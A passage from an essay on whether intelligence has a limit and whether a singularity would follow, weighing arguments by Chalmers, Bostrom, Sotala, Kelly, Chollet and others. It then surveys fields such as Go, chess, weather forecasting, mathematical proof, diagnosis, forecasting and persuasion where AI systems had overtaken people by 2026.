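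The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis supplies the premise missing from Good's argument. Suppose people are at level 1 and the best machine they can design is at 1.1. That machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than their best, at 1.21. The next machine can reach 1.331, and so on.

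Chalmers suggested that a hundredfold gain might count as AI++. The table shows how long that gain takes under the proportionality thesis and three alternatives, each starting from level 1.

| Gain in each generation | Highest level | Generations to a hundredfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every time | No limit | 49 |
| 10% every time, up to a ceiling of 150 | 150 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | About 1.21 | Never |
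| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, or 10% divided by the number of the generation | No limit | About 6 × 10^19 |

A ceiling at 150 does not affect whether AI++ arrives. Chalmers saw this, and wrote that the thesis need only hold over a limited range, such as 100 generations. In the last row intelligence has no ceiling, but the hundredfold gain would take about two trillion years even at one generation a second.

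### Limits and diminishing returns

Chalmers considered three ways self-improvement might fail to start or continue. People might already be near the limit of possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next.

Like Yudkowsky, he thought it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had brought people close to a limit on intelligence. He also doubted that designers would get stuck at a point where every small change makes a system worse. Evolution can only make small changes, but a designer who sees a better design that is very different from the current one can switch to it directly.

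He worried more about diminishing returns. His main answer was that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. He wrote that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is thin evidence because it concerns a single invention and does not put Turing and his computer on the same scale, which the proportionality thesis requires.

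The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran 26 responses, including Hutter's paper on whether intelligence has a maximum. Chalmers, in a reply also called *The Singularity*, counted about seven of them as wholehearted sceptics, and was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller gains can converge to a limit, as in the third row of the table. Chalmers correctly replied that his argument rules out such a series by stipulating a minimum gain in every generation, but this leaves open whether real machines could keep up that gain. Thorstad later challenged Chalmers and Bostrom on this point, with evidence about how research gets harder.

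A teacher who heard Chalmers speak in Berkeley parodied the argument by imagining a superteacher, someone we train to teach better than any existing teacher. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, because a pupil's brain limits how much a teacher can achieve, and a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better. The parody shows that Good's reasoning proves nothing without something like the proportionality thesis, but the thesis could still hold for machines, since their designers can change the hardware as well as the lessons.

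Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or their machines would choose not to build successors. When he raised this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then develop it first.

### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

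Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and whether progress speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes.

This fits the growth equation, dI/dt = c·I^k. If effort is proportional to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is proportional to I^m, then the growth exponent k is 1 − m. If recalcitrance is constant, m is 0 and growth is exponential. If improvement gets easier as the system gets better, m is negative, k is above 1 and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, m is 1 and growth is linear.

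If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, k is −1. With c at 0.1 a year, intelligence then takes about 4.9 million years to rise from 1 to 990, compared with 69 years when recalcitrance is constant. None of these curves has a ceiling, which would require recalcitrance to become infinite at some level of intelligence. If that level is very high, the ceiling matters much less over the next 50 years than how steeply recalcitrance rises just above the human level.

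Bostrom argued that a fast leap was possible. The formula alone cannot support this, because it is close to a definition. Some value of recalcitrance will fit any speed of progress, so the formula gives a forecast only after someone has estimated recalcitrance independently.

### How much better than an expert?

Kaj Sotala asked what human experts do and how far a machine could improve on it. In the 2017 revision of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, he treated intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best achieve a goal.

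He was responding to critics such as the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much beyond a certain point. Forecasters have to consider far more possibilities when they look further ahead. If a forecast's errors double every ten days, measurements a million times as precise extend it by only about 200 days.

Sotala accepted that such limits exist, but saw no reason to think that people are close to them. Experts do well in some fields, such as chess, physics and weather forecasting, and poorly in others, such as stockbroking and clinical psychology. The fields where they do well tend to give quick, clear feedback. Performance in a field can also improve. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

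In an earlier draft, Sotala discussed how people simulate events in their heads. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had announced. A machine with a larger working memory could include many more causes and correct its model after each mistake.

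Sotala's best evidence came from a forecasting tournament. The top participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away, and some of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. So most people, even most of those who volunteer for forecasting tournaments, predict less accurately than is possible. But looking three times as far ahead is a modest gain compared with the orders-of-magnitude improvements that many believers in a singularity expect.

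He concluded that AI could substantially exceed human intelligence, and that nobody could rule out a fast rise. He also guessed that programs with a learned intuition for mathematics, combined with software that checks proofs, might become superhuman mathematicians. That guess looks good after the proofs of autumn 2026. His study supports the weak form of the hypothesis in fields with good feedback, but it does not estimate how far away the ceiling is.

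### Does the absence of a limit make a singularity more likely?

If intelligence has no limit, it cannot have a ceiling too low for a singularity. Someone might give such a ceiling a probability of 0.2, and give a singularity a probability of 0.3 if there is no such ceiling. Accepting the hypothesis would then raise their estimate of a singularity from 0.24 to 0.30.

The table varies the probability of the low ceiling.

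| Probability of a low ceiling | Singularity, before accepting the hypothesis | Singularity, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.297 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

So the inference holds, but it matters only to people who seriously doubted that intelligence could rise far above human level. Chalmers already thought a nearby limit would be surprising, so his estimate would hardly have changed. The strong form of the hypothesis also adds nothing to the weak one here. Someone who is sure that the limit is a million times above human level has already ruled out a low one, so learning that there is no limit leaves their estimate at 0.30.

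Predictions of when superintelligence will arrive still have to rest on other evidence. Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. He based this on estimates of the brain's processing power and of how soon hardware would match it.

The 0.3 may not stay fixed, because someone's reasons for believing that intelligence has no limit could also be reasons for expecting slow progress. If those reasons lowered the 0.3 to 0.2, the overall probability would fall from 0.24 to 0.20, and accepting the hypothesis would have made a singularity less likely. The same would be true of any figure below 0.24, and several arguments could be used to lower the figure that far.

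### Could it make one less likely?

The simplest of these arguments is that if the singularity is the moment when intelligence is complete, and intelligence has no limit, then the singularity can never arrive.

This argument fails because neither sense of "singularity" requires completion. A strict singularity requires that intelligence have no maximum, and a loose one requires machines to pass a human threshold, which does not move as they improve. Chalmers, for instance, measured AI+ and AI++ against people as they are now. The threshold would rise if people enhanced their own minds, and they might then keep up with the machines forever, depending on how fast each side improved.

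A more serious argument is that if intelligence has no limit, the difficulty of understanding it may have none either. The cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti called their version the slowdown hypothesis, in a chapter of the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. They proposed that when researchers succeed in imitating one part of the mind, they discover others that intelligence also needs. In 1959, for example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. Since then the study of vision has branched into colour, motion, depth, attention and face recognition, and each branch has its own unsolved problems.

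They modelled this by giving an artificial system a score, b, between 0 and 1 for each mental process and adding up the shortfalls:

D = Σ (1 − b)

Each shortfall shrinks as research continues, but some processes keep producing new ones, which start with a shortfall of 1. In one example, the number of processes grows by a fifth every five years, so one process becomes about 38 in a century. Research cuts each shortfall by 63% every 25 years, so after a century the original process is within 2% of perfection, but the total shortfall, D, has grown more than tenfold. In a milder version, where later processes matter less and fewer of them produce new ones, D stays around 1 for the whole century.

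Here the absence of a limit counts against the arrival of superintelligence. If intelligence had a fixed number of parts, the branching would stop and D would fall to zero, but that need never happen if there are always more parts to discover.

The weakness is in D, which can be higher for a more capable machine. A machine that has nearly mastered 20 processes and is struggling with 18 more has a higher D than one that has just begun on its only process, though it can do far more. Plebe and Perconti also defined a perfect score without strict reference to people, who would fall short of it too. Machines could therefore overtake people at nearly everything while D kept rising.

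Later results have also weakened the evidence for the hypothesis. Plebe and Perconti wrote that in 20 years nobody had matched a small model of language that Jeffrey Elman built in 1990, and that no artificial system had ever designed a new algorithm. Four years later, Walsh noted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that deep learning had dramatically improved speech recognition, vision and language processing, so one method had helped many branches of AI at once. In 2026, an OpenAI model found a new algorithm, a faster way to multiply tables of numbers.

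Yudkowsky replied in a comment printed with the chapter, pointing out that evolution took far less time to get from Australopithecus to modern humans than from the first brains to Australopithecus. This is the reverse of what one would expect if returns diminished steeply. Brains grew about fourfold between Australopithecus and modern humans, and he thought it odd to call the resulting gains small. This is good evidence about returns below the human level but weaker evidence about returns above it, particularly since much of what people can do today comes from knowledge they accumulated while their brains hardly changed.

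He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron might release an average of 1.0006 others. A gain of 0.06% in each generation of machines would compound to a hundredfold increase after about 7,700 generations, provided the gain did not shrink.

The slowdown hypothesis may still be right in one respect, that each gain will always take more effort than the last. Microsoft's cofounder Paul Allen called a similar effect the "complexity brake". Whether it would push someone's estimate below the break-even point depends on whether the effort required grows faster than the machines' ability to supply it, and the hypothesis that intelligence has no limit can't settle that.

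### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that knowledge can grow forever, because every solution raises new problems and people can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow. But he doubted that minds could be superhuman, because he thought people are already "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand. In his view, a machine could not have ideas of a kind that people are unable to understand. It could be faster than a person or have a better memory, but people could make up for both with computers of their own.

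Deutsch thought that knowledge is unlimited, but that the basic ability to create it does not come in degrees. In that sense, he believed that intelligence has a ceiling and that people have already reached it.

If Deutsch is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity is impossible, and so is what Bostrom called quality superintelligence, a mind vastly cleverer than people and not just faster. But Deutsch's argument allows the two other kinds Bostrom described, one that thinks faster than people and one made up of many smaller minds. Speed can matter even when two machines can run the same programs. A computer from the 1950s could in principle run any program that a modern one can, given enough memory and time, but it would be too slow to run a modern weather model in time to forecast tomorrow's weather.

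Chalmers made a similar point in his reply to McDermott. He wrote that even if no algorithm could be much better than the brain's, a system might do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. People could use computer hardware to match such a system only if they could connect their minds to the hardware closely enough to think at the system's speed.

Walsh denied that speed would do so much. Adapting Vinge's example, he argued that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. But the dog fails because it lacks some ability that people have. If people are universal explainers, they lack no such ability, so a faster person should be able to work out anything that can be worked out by thinking. Walsh's comparison applies to fast human-like minds only if there are abilities above the human level that differ in kind from ours, which Deutsch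 denies, so the two objections undermine each other.

### Walsh on learning to learn

Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He questioned only whether runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

He argued that being good at a task differs from being good at improving, and considered this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, he wrote, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human researchers. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

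The distinction is sound, and it defeats any direct inference from superhuman performance at most tasks to self-improvement. But designing learning algorithms is also a task, and machines can be trained for it. Chalmers's argument requires machines that are good at that particular task, and Walsh's argument doesn't show that they cannot exist.

Walsh also observed that progress in machine learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy. Other algorithms have sometimes improved enormously. Kurzweil, in a comment in Eden and colleagues, cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Human mathematicians developed the better algorithms, so the example is evidence that algorithms had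 room for improvement, but not that machines can improve themselves.

Walsh offered Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can supposedly maintain, as an example of a limit that might emerge from complexity. The example fits his purpose poorly because the number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size across primates, which suggests that a larger brain would have a higher limit.

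### Kelly's finite dimensions

Kevin Kelly attacked the premise more directly in his essay for The Technium, where he listed "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among five assumptions that he said lacked evidence. He argued that temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is probably finite too. He also asked what evidence there is that humans are not already at that limit.

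The physics of computation supports him against the strong form of the hypothesis, at least for any bounded region of space. But a finite limit can still be far above human intelligence. Light travels about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter, so knowing that speed has a universal limit doesn't help much in predicting how much faster than people a machine can go.

Yudkowsky calls this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot, but which nobody could survive in a flame-resistant suit. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly called the Singularity Institute.

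Kelly's question about people is harder to answer from first principles. Brains may be close to a physical limit. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* discusses whether thermodynamics restricts any intelligence made of neurons, and the scientists interviewed for it generally thought the question worth considering. But a limit on neurons would not apply to chips, and even Walsh expected the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than those on brains. Kelly gave no reason to think that people are at the top, whereas Chalmers had pointed out that it would be a great coincidence if they were.

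Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions does not defeat Chalmers's argument, which Chalmers had already restated without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only an ability, G, that helps its owner create systems with more of G, and another ability, H, that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G could be programming and H scientific reasoning. If each generation of programmers can produce better programmers, both abilities increase rapidly, whether or not they are aspects of a single quantity.

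Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives a simpler answer, that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way that most concepts do. Neither reply shows that the abilities people care about will improve together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* develops a nonlinear view of intelligence like Kelly's. It predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and warns against inferring broad ability from a high score on one kind of test. Kelly's point is therefore still useful as a warning that an explosion in programming ability might leave other abilities behind.

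Kelly also looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and asked Kurzweil for some. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each extra level takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion, since exponentially growing effort would produce only steady progress. But whether progress counts as steady depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. If each level lets a machine complete projects ten times as long, the length of project it can handle grows exponentially.

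### "Thinkism"

Kelly's best argument, which would hold even if intelligence had no limit, is against what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out. He argued that a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

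Yudkowsky agreed that learning takes some experience, but replied that it might take very little. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, without comparable gains in the computers they used for experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast.

That guess amounts to assuming that about 2% of the work has to continue at its old pace. If the true share is 10%, even infinitely fast thinking speeds up research at most tenfold, and if the share is half, at most twofold. Neither Kelly nor Yudkowsky measured the share, which is surely much smaller in mathematics than in medicine. Kelly's objection holds wherever the share is large, even if intelligence has no limit. He accepted that some kind of AI singularity was possible, but thought it highly unlikely.

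### Chollet on minds and their environments

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence as something inside a single problem-solving program.

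He thought intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, upbringing and culture. In passages that MIRI quotes, he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He compared improving a brain on its own to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which does not raise output if nothing else changes.

Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which he summarised as showing that no method beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered with an old rule for predicting coin tosses, Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of another head at

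(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for instance, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 5/6. A program that always answers 73% is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well on that coin, and it also works on coins with any other steady bias. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which the rule would miss. None of the three can beat chance on a sequence without any pattern, but Yudkowsky's reply succeeds on this point because the real world is full of patterns, which gives a more general method an advantage.

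He also had a good answer to Chollet's argument that if brainpower were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world. He replied that no genius has a brain 100 times the normal size or 10,000 times as fast, so the lives of geniuses are little evidence of what such a brain could do. Chollet's reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would also imply that people could never reach the Moon.

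Chollet's argument about civilisation was stronger. He argued that most human problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions, and that it took billions of people to bring AI this far. He expected superhuman AI to emerge from this process over centuries, so he accepted that intelligence can exceed the human level. But he denied that any one system could then outdo the civilisation that produced it.

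Chollet added that civilisation has long improved itself with only linear results, and that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant percentage. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown that way. He broadly agreed that science had not sped up in recent decades, but blamed human bureaucracy. The economy is a fair counterexample to Chollet's general claim, but it has typically taken decades to double, which is far too slow to count as an explosion.

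Yudkowsky's main evidence against Chollet was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. Within three days it was far better than any person, although people had built up knowledge of the game over centuries. This refutes the general claim that a single system cannot outdo a civilisation's work on a problem.

But Go is an unusually convenient environment. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could generate as much experience as its computers allowed, and every game ended in a clear result. Mathematics is similar in that a proof checker can grade any number of attempts. Nobody has the exact rules of a living cell or an economy. A system working on those has to wait for real-world results, so Chollet's claim that the environment determines how fast a system can improve is much harder to dismiss there.

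## Where machines have passed people, 2016 to 2026

When Walsh, Kelly and Chollet wrote their objections, machines had surpassed the best people at very little besides games. By December 2026, machines had done so in several kinds of serious work, so we can now look for limits one field at a time instead of arguing about intelligence in general.

### Go and chess

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. On DeepMind's own Elo scale that version stood at 3,739 points. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 the following year. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score per game of

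1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 1,446 points means that the older program, which was already good enough to beat Lee, would win about one game in 4,000. People had studied Go for more than 2,000 years and still had a lot of room to improve.

In chess, by contrast, the margin was small. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned several games by playing against itself, played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, according to results DeepMind published in 2018. That score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points.

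The best chess programs have since improved to ratings somewhat above 3,600 on hobbyists' lists. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. With a gap of 750 points, Carlsen could expect about one win or two draws in 75 games. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings by playing one another, not people.

The top programs now draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers have to start them from lopsided positions to get any winners. Draws also limit how high a rating can go. The table shows how far a perfect player's rating would exceed that of a program it sometimes beats and otherwise draws with.

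| Games the perfect player wins | Its score | Its lead in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 2% | 51% | 7 |

If today's chess programs could draw nine games in ten against a perfect player, the ceiling would be only 35 rating points above them. They are already more than 700 points above the best human. Nobody knows whether they could draw that often. Two programs with the same blind spot will draw with each other, but a perfect player might exploit it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, but nobody has proved it.

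In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey uses chess as a model for intelligence in general. He thinks computers will probably hit a limit like ours, but at some multiple of our ability. Chess is a poor model for this because the flattening comes partly from the rules. Like Hutter's tic-tac-toe, chess has a result that no amount of skill can improve on. Go, as usually scored, has no draws, so a small advantage in skill continues to produce wins.

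*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a more direct test, in which Stockfish searched each of 100 middlegame chess positions to different depths. The test compared its choices with the best three moves from a search of 2^34 positions (about 17 billion), which took around four hours. Stockfish was no more likely to pick one of those three moves after searching 2^30 positions than after searching 2^23, even though the larger search covered 128 times as many.

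This could mean that Stockfish was close to perfect, or that many positions have several equally good moves. It could also be a limit of the method. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second, because its neural network judged them better. A few months after the paper came out, Stockfish adopted a small neural network of its own and gained roughly 100 points, so better judgement could still improve it even though more search had stopped helping much.

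### The weather

Weather forecasting has a ceiling that meteorologists can estimate. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in the starting measurements grow by a roughly constant factor in each period of time. If the starting error is e and it grows by a factor of g each day, then after t days it is e·g^t. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens after

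T = log(E/e)/log(g)

days. To gain one more day, forecasters have to divide the starting error by g, and for a second day they have to divide it by g again. Ten more days require measurements g^10 times as precise.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* demonstrates this with a simple rule, in which each value is the square of the last one minus 1.9. If the starting value is 0.5, an error of one ten-billionth in measuring it ruins the prediction after about 49 steps. Measuring it a million times as precisely extends the prediction only to 74 steps, so each extra step requires about 1.7 times the precision.

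The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues estimated that measurements ten times as precise would extend everyday forecasts from about ten days to as many as fifteen. Further precision would add less and less. The 2020 paper cites such studies to put the limit on local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data, and that limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

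Shorter-range forecasts could still be improved too. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, AFP reported that November. Conventional forecasting has usually taken about a decade to gain a day. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that, as of 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and had roughly matched them on the storms' strength. The model learned from records of past weather and storms, so the extra day did not require a new generation of satellites.

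*Limits of the Technological Singularity* draws a much broader conclusion from chaos, which is that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people, if at all. It reaches this conclusion by treating intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it. But an intelligent agent can often avoid making long predictions. A driver doesn't know where the car would be in ten minutes if nobody touched the wheel, but gets home by making small corrections along the way. And some of the most valuable intellectual work, such as proving theorems, doesn't involve a chaotic system.

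The paper also concedes that small advantages can be worth a great deal. A machine could dominate trading if it could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals. A chess player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

### Mathematics

Nobody has seen a sign of a ceiling in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, in the same release as the Unique Games proof, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

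That count probably overstates how far the model is ahead of people, since many open problems are open only because few mathematicians have worked on them. Famous problems are better evidence. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and generations of the best mathematicians failed to prove it. It says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some easily explained ones, lie on a single line. It implies that the prime numbers thin out very regularly. There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 2 × 10^10.

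On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

The volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

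Nobody has read the whole proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, reading them would take about seven years. Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will also take years. The proof is relevant to the dispute about whether machines could have thoughts that people cannot understand, but so far the obstacle seems to be its length. A person could follow any single step, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which people developed.

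Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space that can be stretched continuously into a sphere can also be stretched into one smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible, and Lean has checked the main result.

These results refute the idea that people were near the limit of what anyone could prove, but they do not measure how much room for improvement is left. We have no scale for how far a problem that resisted mathematicians for 167 years was beyond them, and mathematics has no hardest problem to mark an upper limit. The field also suits machines unusually well, since proof checkers give them quick feedback.

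### Diagnosis

Medicine has slower feedback, and tests of diagnostic skill have a maximum score. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

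On the hard cases, the physicians scored 36% and the system scored 83%, which is a very large gap. But the physicians were generalists. Hospitals would normally send such cases to specialists, who should do better, so the system's lead over the best human diagnosticians must be smaller. The study cannot show how much of the remaining 17 points any doctor or machine could gain, because some patients' tests do not contain enough information to tell one disease from another.

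### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they think there are few real-world tasks like chess, in which human limitations matter so much that AI can far outperform people. Machines win at chess because they are fast, they argue, and speed is irrelevant in most areas. In many other areas, they think people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error caused by randomness in the world.

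They gave two testable examples. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Irreducible error has a simple formula in forecasting. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster says q. If the penalty is the square of the difference between q and what happens, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average penalty is

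(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the forecaster. If p is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.6, the mistake contributes 0.01 and the randomness 0.21. Removing the mistake entirely would only lower the total from 0.22 to 0.21. If trained people are usually that close to p, forecasting has very little room for improvement.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. An election is less uncertain for someone who has seen the early returns than for someone who has only read the newspapers. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI agent that interpreted Amharic election results from the website of Ethiopia's election board to answer a question in a forecasting tournament. De Neufville, who works with the company that built the agent, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Irreducible error falls as a forecaster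 gets more information, so it is not a fixed limit.

### AI against expert forecasters

The best evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which gives a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Many earlier claims that AI had caught up relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, explains that such tests are unreliable because the answer may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it through a search engine that dates articles wrongly.

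*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the AI team's score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
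| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, so the two teams are level as far as anyone can tell. But four of the ten professionals finished above every AI system.

Other researchers reached a similar result in July 2026 with ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

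But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

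Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether anyone on ForecastBench could beat the price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did better, including the superforecasters' median. We would expect this result if market prices were already close to the irreducible error, but also if most systems start from the price and adjust it badly. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and if so, the market is not at the limit either.

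*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. For forecasting, this is premature. AI systems improved quickly and now match the professionals, which is consistent with people being near the limit of forecasting skill or well below it. The AI team's score should stay around zero if people are near the limit and keep rising if they are not, just as chess programs passed the human level without slowing down. The score has been near zero for only two seasons, which is too few to tell whether it will rise.

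De Neufville expects further gains because some of the systems' faults look easy to fix, such as their frequent failure to open web pages that people can read. The professionals may also improve, since they use AI themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which a language model from 2023 made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If both sides keep learning from each other, the score could stay near zero for years even if neither is close to a limit.

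### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion changed within six months. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined the existing studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The studies varied a lot, and the result depended on the model and the kind of conversation.

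Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against much stronger opponents, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind about an issue such as a British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

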